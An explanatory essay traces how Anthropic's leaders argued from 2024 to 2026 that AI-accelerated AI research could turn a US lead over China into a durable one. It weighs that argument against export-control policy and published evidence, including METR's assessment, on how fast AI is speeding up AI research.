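# Anthropic's argument that self-improving AI could make a US lead over China last

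## Background: AI development, chips and the US–China contest

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Since 2024, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its policy staff have argued that the United States could turn a modest lead over China in AI into a lasting one, because AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. They use this argument to justify strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, and a coalition of democracies that holds the lead. Understanding the argument requires some knowledge of how companies build AI models, who makes the chips, and what it means for a country to be "ahead".

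### Anthropic and Dario Amodei

Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014. At OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-wrote a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" (Willison, 2025, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a note on Amodei's essay of the same name). He then founded Anthropic with OpenAI colleagues. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, lists him as chief executive and his sister, Daniela Amodei, as president.

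Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to a CNBC report that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Its argument about China also relies on AI building AI.

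Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models and also campaigns on the policy that governs them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this as a single strategy of building carefully, publishing safety methods that competitors can adopt, and pressing governments for guardrails. He concedes that although leading gives the company more influence over others, it also speeds up the whole field.

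Anthropic's dealings with the US government are just as mixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes that in June 2026, according to press reports, half a dozen of the company's engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. It adds that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that month to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns.

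### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training finds good values for these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a huge body of internet writing, and the training software adjusts the weights a little after each error. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming exercises, and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei describes the second stage as a new focus of 2024 and says that every company was still spending little on it. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international expert assessment, gains now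 come increasingly from "post-training", the refinement that follows the main training run.

AI development depends on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The final training run uses only part of it. Researchers also need chips to try out ideas, most of which fail, and running the finished model (called "inference") takes more chips as more customers use it. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it cost about $6 million to train its V3 model, which came close to leading American models on some tasks in late 2024. Amodei pointed to reports that the company owned some 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. Both figures could be right, since the $6 million covers one training run and the $1 billion covers chips for a whole research programme.

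Scaling laws are the reason companies buy so much compute. They are the observation that, other things equal, more training compute yields steadily better results across a wide range of tasks. Amodei illustrates this with made-up round numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds the same 20 points. If *C* is the training cost in millions of dollars, the illustration amounts to

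score = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(*C*)

which holds only for the range he mentions, since no score can pass 100%.

Algorithmic progress means improving methods so that a model reaches the same performance with less compute. Amodei expresses such an improvement as a "compute multiplier". With a twofold multiplier, the 40% result costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% result costs $50 million instead of $100 million. In the formula, *C* becomes 2*C*. A company can keep the savings, or keep spending $10 million and score about 46%. Amodei observes that companies do the latter, because a smarter model is worth more to them than a cheaper one.

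He reports that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. A 2020 paper from his team estimated the combined gain at 1.68 times a year, and by January 2025 his own guess was about 4 times a year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 million today costs $25 million in a year and a little over $6 million in two. A latecomer who has kept up with the methods pays much less than the pioneer did to reach the same level, although by then the pioneer has usually advanced further.

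Data and talent are the other two inputs. Models need large amounts of good text to learn from, and reinforcement learning needs well-made tasks with answers that software can check. Talented researchers and engineers find the multipliers and keep training runs on tens of thousands of chips from crashing. The inputs also depend on one another, because a researcher with a clever idea still needs chips to test it. *2028* (2026), the policy paper that sets out Anthropic's position on China most fully, says that Chinese developers have world-class talent, plenty of data and cheap energy but lack compute. It even calls the other inputs "irrelevant" where compute is insufficient.

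### AI that assists research and AI that builds its successor

AI can now partly automate much of the work of building a new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). It also describes how a human employee's tasks grow with experience. A newcomer gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. Someone more experienced gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

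Anthropic said its models had reached the first two of these steps but still fell well short on the third, which requires judgement about goals. An AI at that stage writes the code and runs the experiments, while people choose the direction and judge the outcome. With this help, people develop the next model sooner, and that model is a better assistant. The *research feedback loop* is this process, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI while people still take part.

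*Recursive self-improvement* is the end point of that loop, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

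The research feedback loop and recursive self-improvement differ in what limits their pace. In the feedback loop, human attention remains a limit. Anthropic found that once its models produced far more code, its engineers could not review it fast enough. Under recursive self-improvement, the company expects the pace to depend entirely on the available compute and on how fast the systems find more efficient methods. Chips would then replace researchers as well as equip them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes a milder form of this shift, in which a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments in parallel.

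People, including those at Anthropic, use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses it for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he says is already starting across the industry. Two months later, he wrote of speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", meaning the end point of that process. Readers who apply this stricter sense to the September sentence will think he claimed far more than he did.

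### Chips, export controls and two ways to share a model

No single country makes an advanced AI chip from start to finish. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits beside the processor, from suppliers including Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chip factories depend on equipment from a few specialised firms. The best known, ASML in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China's leading alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, with its Ascend chips.

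*Export controls* are the US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Limits on chips reduce the compute that Chinese developers can buy now, while limits on equipment, especially EUV machines, make it harder for Chinese factories to produce comparable chips later. The rules are less clear for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Anthropic wants tighter rules on these machines and their servicing. The US introduced the chip controls in 2022 and has revised them several times since. When Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, the rules covered the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, so a Chinese company could rent the same hardware in a Southeast Asian data centre. The US moved to narrow this gap that November.

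Chips are one route to a strong model, and *distillation* is another. It means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, without seeing the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attacks" for campaigns in which China-based developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American provider and harvest answers in bulk. The company describes this as industrial espionage but also asks Congress to clarify that the practice is illegal, which suggests that the law is not yet clear.

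The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download the model, run it, modify it and remove its safeguards. A closed, or proprietary, model such as Claude stays on the developer's servers, and customers reach it only through an account that the developer can suspend. American and Chinese companies both release open-weight models, but these are a much larger part of the Chinese companies' business. By May 2026 Anthropic saw signs that some Chinese companies were starting to hold back their best work.

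### Who is ahead, and what "ahead" means

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The American lead depends on a few companies. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three US frontier champions and a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

A lead can be measured in time, as in "months behind", or in distance, and the two can give quite different impressions. If two cars leave town on the same road a minute apart, and their drivers speed up and slow down at the same places, the second car is 500 metres behind when both are doing 30 kilometres an hour on the outskirts. When both are doing 120 on the motorway, it is two kilometres behind. The delay is still one minute, but the cars cover four times the distance in that minute.

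The delay corresponds to the *time lead*, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The distance corresponds to the *capability gap*, which is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's on the same date. If *A*(*t*) is the leader's level on date *t* and *B*(*t*) is the follower's, the capability gap is *A*(*t*) − *B*(*t*), and the time lead is the length of time *L* for which *B*(*t* + *L*) = *A*(*t*). When everyone's progress speeds up, the capability gap can widen while the time lead stays the same or shrinks.

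*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' scores on a common index on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337. This capability gap of 31 points means little to anyone who does not know the index. A gap in time is easier to grasp, and an earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. But that figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, not how long a Chinese developer will need to reach 368, which nobody can measure until one does. The comparison also leaves out models that US and Chinese companies have not released.

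Anthropic's claim is about a *durable lead*, which here means a time lead that lasts or grows for years, though not necessarily forever, despite the follower's efforts.

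## What Anthropic's leaders have argued, from 2024 to 2026

Amodei first wrote about a lasting AI advantage for democracies without saying that self-improving AI would help produce it. He raised that possibility in January 2025, and by May 2026 Anthropic was stating it without qualification in a policy paper. Between those dates and afterwards, the company's leaders also defended the same export controls on other grounds, so it takes some care to tell how much of their case depends on self-improving AI.

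### 2024 and 2025: a footnote becomes a possibility

The phrase "durable advantage" dates to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about medicine, poverty and work. He assumes that companies will soon build *powerful AI*, meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

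Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to have a clear advantage in this technology, "even just a temporary one", and calls the plan an "entente strategy". The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer its benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", he writes, and he calls the optimistic result an "eternal 1991". The phrase refers to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and to Francis Fukuyama's thesis from that period that liberal democracy had triumphed for good.

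In Amodei's account, military strength and diplomacy make this advantage last, and AI that builds better AI plays no role. He discusses self-improving AI in a footnote. He expects it to happen but thinks "its effect will be smaller than you might imagine", because factors other than intelligence, such as the speed of physical experiments, will eventually limit progress. The footnote is about the pace of science outside AI, so it does not rule out that a lead in AI could help a country extend that lead. But if Amodei had thought self-improvement would decide the contest with China, he probably would not have confined it to a footnote.

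The idea of compounding appeared a few months later in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger 2025), a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 6 January 2025 addressed to the incoming administration. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argued that whoever advanced most over the next four years would be much stronger for decades, "given that AI gains will likely compound on one another". They did not explain what compounds. AI could speed up AI research, or it could raise profits that pay for more AI. Only the speedup in research is the research feedback loop. The compounding claim is a supporting point in a piece that mainly argues that chip controls work and that China is getting around them.

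Amodei made the mechanism explicit on 29 January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips. He was certain that several American companies would have that many, and he described two possible worlds, one in which China had them too and one in which it did not.

If China gets the chips, Amodei foresees a *bipolar* world in which both countries have powerful AI, or "geniuses in a datacenter". He doubts that this world would stay balanced, because even with equal AI, China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses. Together with its large industrial base, that could help it take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything". If China does not get the chips, only the US and its allies have such systems, and the world is *unipolar*, at least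 for a time. Amodei says it is unclear whether that would last, but he sees "at least the possibility" that, because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

The self-improvement loop matters less in this essay than later summaries might suggest. Amodei's case against the bipolar world doesn't depend on it, because the danger there is what China would do with AI no better than America's. He brings up the loop only when discussing the unipolar world, where it might extend an outcome he already prefers. He adds in a footnote that the aim is to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that they should still enjoy AI's benefits in science and medicine.

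An early objection to the choice between two worlds came from 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, which quoted the passage and replied that an American and a Chinese "AI dystopia" are not the only options. The scheme also has a gap, because it depends on whether China gets millions of chips. If China reached that threshold 18 months late, the world would be unipolar at first and bipolar afterwards. Anthropic later dropped the threshold and began to measure the lead in months.

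For the rest of 2025, the company mostly argued for a US lead without appealing to self-improving AI. On 6 March, Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for ideas on an AI Action Plan with a letter backing the goal of maintaining and strengthening America's "dominance and leadership" in AI. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, counted six recommendations, including tighter chip controls and government oversight of security testing. A reader's summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, also lists stronger security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of new power supply, about 4% of US grid capacity. A government that expected powerful AI within two years could support all of these measures without believing that self-improving AI would make a lead last.

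Anthropic did become more definite about the date. In its account of the submission, it said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a further submission in April, addressed a new US rule on chip exports worldwide and argued for controls on grounds of national security and economic prosperity.

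On 2 December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, gave evidence to a Senate subcommittee. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Washington can influence that access, but it can do little about China's ample electricity, large pool of talent or manufacturing base, which is more than twice the size of America's. Chhabra described the American lead as "neither inevitable nor permanent", and he tied "durable strategic advantage" to adoption. A country could lead in building models and still lose the "marathon" if its companies, army and intelligence services were slow to use them.

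### 2026: the loop moves to the centre, and out again

On 26 January 2026, eight weeks after the hearing, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). A year earlier, he had said that AI could "eventually" help to make smarter AI. In the essay, he wrote, "This loop has already started". AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, and he thought a model that autonomously builds its successor might be only one or two years away.

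Amodei uses the loop to answer the objection that countries might be able to defend themselves with their own drones and cyberdefences if a dictatorship used powerful AI for drone swarms, cyberattacks and propaganda. He replies that these defences would work only if the AI behind them were comparably powerful, so they depend on a balance of power in AI, which the loop threatens. Since each generation of AI can help build the next, he sees "a risk of a runaway advantage", in which the leader may extend its lead and "may be difficult to catch up with". He concludes that an authoritarian country must not be the one that "gets to this loop first".

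Here self-improving AI is described as a danger that anyone might pose, rather than as a possible benefit to America, as it was in January 2025. A Chinese official who accepted this reasoning would also have the same reason to hurry as an American one.

Towards the end of the essay, Amodei gives a second, much more modest account of what a lead is for. He proposes to slow the autocracies "for a few years" by denying them chips, which would give democracies a buffer they can "spend" on building AI more carefully. In a footnote, he says that slowing them for longer is impossible, because on longer timescales "they will build their own chips".

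Amodei never fully explains how the runaway advantage relates to the buffer of a few years. If the advantage keeps growing, a few years may be enough to decide the contest, and China's own chips will arrive too late to matter. Otherwise, the controls give the US only those few years. He thinks the critical period for building powerful AI very probably falls within the years China needs to catch up in chips, but he does not say what he expects after that.

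Anthropic gave the mechanism its firmest wording on 14 May 2026, in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. The passage answers people who worry that a shortage of chips will drive Chinese developers to invent more efficient methods. Better methods, the company replies, are "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Its reasoning runs in steps:

1. A company with more compute can run more experiments.
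2. With more experiments it discovers more algorithmic improvements.
3. Each improvement gets more out of the compute it already has.
4. As models take over more of the research, this cycle tightens, and the models help to build their own successors.

Hence "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead".

This differs from the mechanism in Amodei's essays, where a better AI helps its owner build the next one, so a leader would benefit even with no more chips than its rival. In the May paper, the advantage begins with chips, which allow more experiments and, later, more AI researchers working in parallel. Such a lead should last about as long as the chip advantage, and Amodei expects China to make its own chips eventually. Anthropic also expects advanced models to shorten semiconductor development cycles, so an AI lead might help renew the chip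 lead that produced it. But it says this in a passage of the paper on military technology and does not use it to explain why the lead would last.

Most of the paper concerns policy, and it presents the choice as two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, Washington has tightened the chip controls and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a breakthrough model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI underpins the world economy, and Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Anthropic also describes a self-reinforcing diplomatic cycle, in which the lead makes the US a more attractive partner, and a larger coalition brings a bigger market and more say over the rules.

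In the bad scenario, policymakers have left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese developers are a few months behind. They rent or smuggle American chips, distil American models and use those models in their own research. China makes up for the remaining gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, offering cheap models that are good enough. In introducing the paper, Anthropic warns that China might even overtake the US, but this does not happen in the scenario. The scenario's gap between American and Chinese models is close to the one in May 2026, when the company put the American lead at several months or more.

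AI speeds up AI research in both of these futures, but they differ in who can get chips and use American models. So even on Anthropic's account, self-improving AI does not secure a US lead by itself. In the bad scenario it partly helps China, because Chinese researchers can use American AI.

The aim, according to the paper, is to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic says that this "may be possible" if governments act now, that the opportunity may not last, and that people will probably look back on 2026 as the "breakaway opportunity for American AI". But it objects to the word "race", which can give "the false impression that there is a finish line" after which one side has won, and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage". Locking in a lead is compatible with an ongoing contest if it means securing a lead of a certain size by 2028, but is hard to reconcile with one if it means ending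 the contest.

A month later, in June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* based its case for tighter controls and a democratic coalition on AI's usefulness in war and the economy. A country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. Facing it with AI three years out of date might be like pitting medieval swordsmen against Marines from the Second World War. Amodei mentions AI that builds AI when he discusses economic growth, in a footnote on risks, and in a list of dangers that regulators should test for, but he does not connect it with the lead over China.

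The key phrases became firmer over time, from "at least the possibility" in January 2025 to "a risk of a runaway advantage" in January 2026 and "compounds" in May 2026. This is probably in part because by 2026 Anthropic could watch AI speeding up the company's own work. The change also partly reflects who was writing and for whom. Amodei's personal essays use "may" and "could", while the unhedged "compounds" comes from a company paper written to persuade policymakers. Even in that paper, Anthropic is sure only of the mechanism, and it presents the lead as something the US could still lose through its policy choices.

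### Four things a "lead" can mean

A lead measured in time can last without growing. If Chinese developers take 18 months to match the level American developers reach in January 2028, and still take 18 months to match the levels of 2030 and 2032, the lead has lasted even though China eventually reaches each level.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is superiority great enough for one side to impose its will on all others. No particular length of lead guarantees it. Eighteen months might be enough if AI progress in that time added enough military power, but even ten years might not be if nuclear weapons still deterred the leader. *Permanent lock-in* means that nobody can undo the result, whether that result is one country's supremacy or a dictatorship's hold over its own people. "Lock in" has a much weaker meaning in the phrase "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

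Seven of the texts contain claims about how long a lead would last or what it would be worth. A dash marks a text with no such claim.

| Text | Time lead | Durable lead | Decisive strategic advantage | Permanent lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024 | yes, perhaps temporary | possible | the coalition's aim, or close to it | a hope ("eternal 1991") |
| Amodei and Pottinger, January 2025 | yes | likely, with effects for decades | – | – |
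| Amodei, January 2025 | yes | possible | a fear, if China dominates | – |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | as large as possible | only with fast adoption | – | denied |
| Amodei, January 2026 | a few years from chip controls | a risk, whoever leads | a fear | a fear, under AI-run dictatorship |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 12–24 months by 2028 | yes, with the right policies | – | denied ("finish line") |
| Amodei, June 2026 | three years, as an illustration | – | implied by the Marines comparison | a fear, for repression |

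Over these 20 months, Anthropic's leaders argued more strongly that a lead can sustain itself, but less strongly that it could last forever. The most sweeping phrase, "eternal 1991", comes from the earliest essay, published in 2024, in which self-improving AI had no role. By the time Anthropic wrote that advantages compound, it was also denying that anyone could conclusively win. Critics who accuse the company of promising permanent American supremacy through self-improving AI are combining the ending of the 2024 essay with the mechanism of the 2026 paper.

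### The argument as seven premises

The May 2026 paper comes closest to containing the whole argument. With steps from the other texts filled in, it runs:

1. Powerful AI is near, probably no more than a few years away.
2. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
3. This speed-up favours whoever is ahead, so the time lead holds or grows.
4. The leader can keep its lead from leaking to the follower.
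5. Chips are the input that the leader can deny.
6. A lead in AI becomes lasting military and economic power.
7. Democracies should be the ones to hold it.

The third premise does not follow from the second, because AI could make research ten times faster in both countries without lengthening the time lead, just as the two cars on the motorway stayed a minute apart. For the lead to grow, the leader has to gain more from AI than the follower does when it reaches the same stage. Amodei and Anthropic's May paper give different reasons for expecting this, and either could be true without the other. Amodei's is that the leader has better AI to do research with, and the paper's is that the leader has more chips.

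Anthropic discusses the fourth premise less explicitly than the others, although the bad 2028 scenario depends on that premise failing. It writes most about leaks through distillation. Ordinary use also matters, because a Chinese company whose engineers work with an American model gets some of the benefit of the loop without having built the model. Chhabra told the senators that Anthropic had barred majority Chinese-owned companies from Claude wherever they operated, and that to his knowledge no other frontier developer had gone as far.

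Timing links the first premise to the fifth. If chip controls hold China back for only a few years, powerful AI has to arrive within those years for the argument to work. Amodei believes it will. If it were 15 years away, China would have its own chips well before then, and the lead that the controls had protected might be gone.

The sixth premise, about what a lead is worth, holds only if AI is a dominant source of power and a lead of months or a few years is long enough to matter. Amodei supports the first condition with his analogy of soldiers and swordsmen. The seventh and last premise, about who should have the lead, is a judgement about political systems. The first six don't favour democracies, and if China were ahead, they would describe how it could stay ahead. This is why Amodei treats the self-improvement loop as both an opportunity and a threat, and why he also wants limits on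 what democratic governments may do with AI.

### What survives if a lead does not feed on itself

If the third premise is false, and AI speeds up research everywhere without helping the leader more than the follower, much of the programme would still stand, including its main policy of not selling chips to China. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he would oppose such sales "even if the timeline to powerful AI were substantially longer". That sets aside the first premise rather than the third, but his reason does not depend on the self-improvement loop. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America sells it, so sales would not make it dependent on American chips. They would only give its AI developers a large boost in the years before that industry is ready.

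The military case for controls also holds, since an army with AI three years out of date is at a serious disadvantage whether or not the gap is widening. So does the argument about repression, which requires only that more compute make a surveillance state more effective. The cases for safety testing, better security at AI companies and sharing AI's benefits among allies never relied on the self-improvement loop. Measures against distillation would, if anything, become more important, because a leader that cannot count on extending its lead has to protect it.

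However, chip controls would achieve less. They would delay China by a few years, and governments would have to keep renewing that delay as Chinese factories improved. Most of the delay's value would depend on what democracies did in the meantime. Chhabra's "marathon" of adoption would then matter more than it does in the May paper, where Anthropic ranks model quality first.

Anthropic warns that decisions made in 2026 will determine the future of AI, and describes a once-in-a-generation opportunity. These claims make most sense if a gap that opens now will widen by itself, and they would be weakened more than the rest of its argument if it did not. In that case, closing a loophole in 2028 would still do much of the good of closing it in 2026, and a mistake in 2026 would shorten the US lead by some months, which the US could later try to regain.

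## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The second premise, that AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is the easiest of the seven to test because the companies doing the research now publish figures on it. The figures all show a speed-up, but its size varies widely among them. Some measure how much work people and models complete, while others measure how fast the models improve. Nearly all come from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

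### More code, and what it is worth

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest account from inside a company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. But lines of code measure quantity, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

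In March 2026, the company also asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

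Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. So in under a year, on one fixed task with a clear goal and an automatic score, Claude went from roughly matching a few hours of skilled work to far exceeding it. The result doesn't mean that real training runs have become 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

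Outside tests of publicly available models also found rapid gains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Why faster coding need not mean equally fast progress

Suppose a research team spends 60% of its time on work that AI makes ten times as fast, and 40% on work that AI does not help with at all. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 6 days for the first part and 40 for the second. That is 46 days in all, so the team moves about 2.2 times as fast, not ten times. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the speed-up of the whole is

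1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 40 days of work would remain, so the team could never go more than 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. New work, such as the code review that has held up Anthropic's engineers, can reduce the speed-up further. If the team needs 10 extra days to review what the AI wrote, the speed-up falls to 1.8.

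OpenAI's figures suggest that AI helps with some parts of research more than others. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's measures of code and experiments. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's claim that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. That figure measures the volume of work, and people still have to decide which results to pursue.

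OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand to an agent, so the success rate on all work of that length could well be lower.

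The same logic makes Anthropic's eightfold rise in code hard to explain. Thomas Kwa of METR, some of whose colleagues disagree with his conclusions, considers the case where all work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that other work originally took half of people's time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. For an eightfold rise, it would have to have taken no more than an eighth of their time, which seems low for a research company. So either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or a lot of the new code is worth less than the old. Another explanation in the same discussion is that teams now test more product ideas in code because doing so is easy, but find good ones about as often as before.

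### METR's estimate of the overall pace

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve avoids most of these problems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

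METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

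That interval understates the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR said the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that out.

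METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, such as from adding chips more quickly, did not explain the company's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and said that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and list what was missing, but it said much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have some public evidence for the size of the acceleration, but must rely mostly on METR's judgment about its cause. Anthropic's reason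 for the cuts suggests that rivals could copy part of the speed-up if they knew how it worked, which could make a lead harder to keep.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, more compute.

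In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, its central estimate was just under two, and it commented that it might plausibly exceed that. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

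Early in November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it has not said that its current models have doubled the pace of research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the published findings show that current models probably have doubled the pace.

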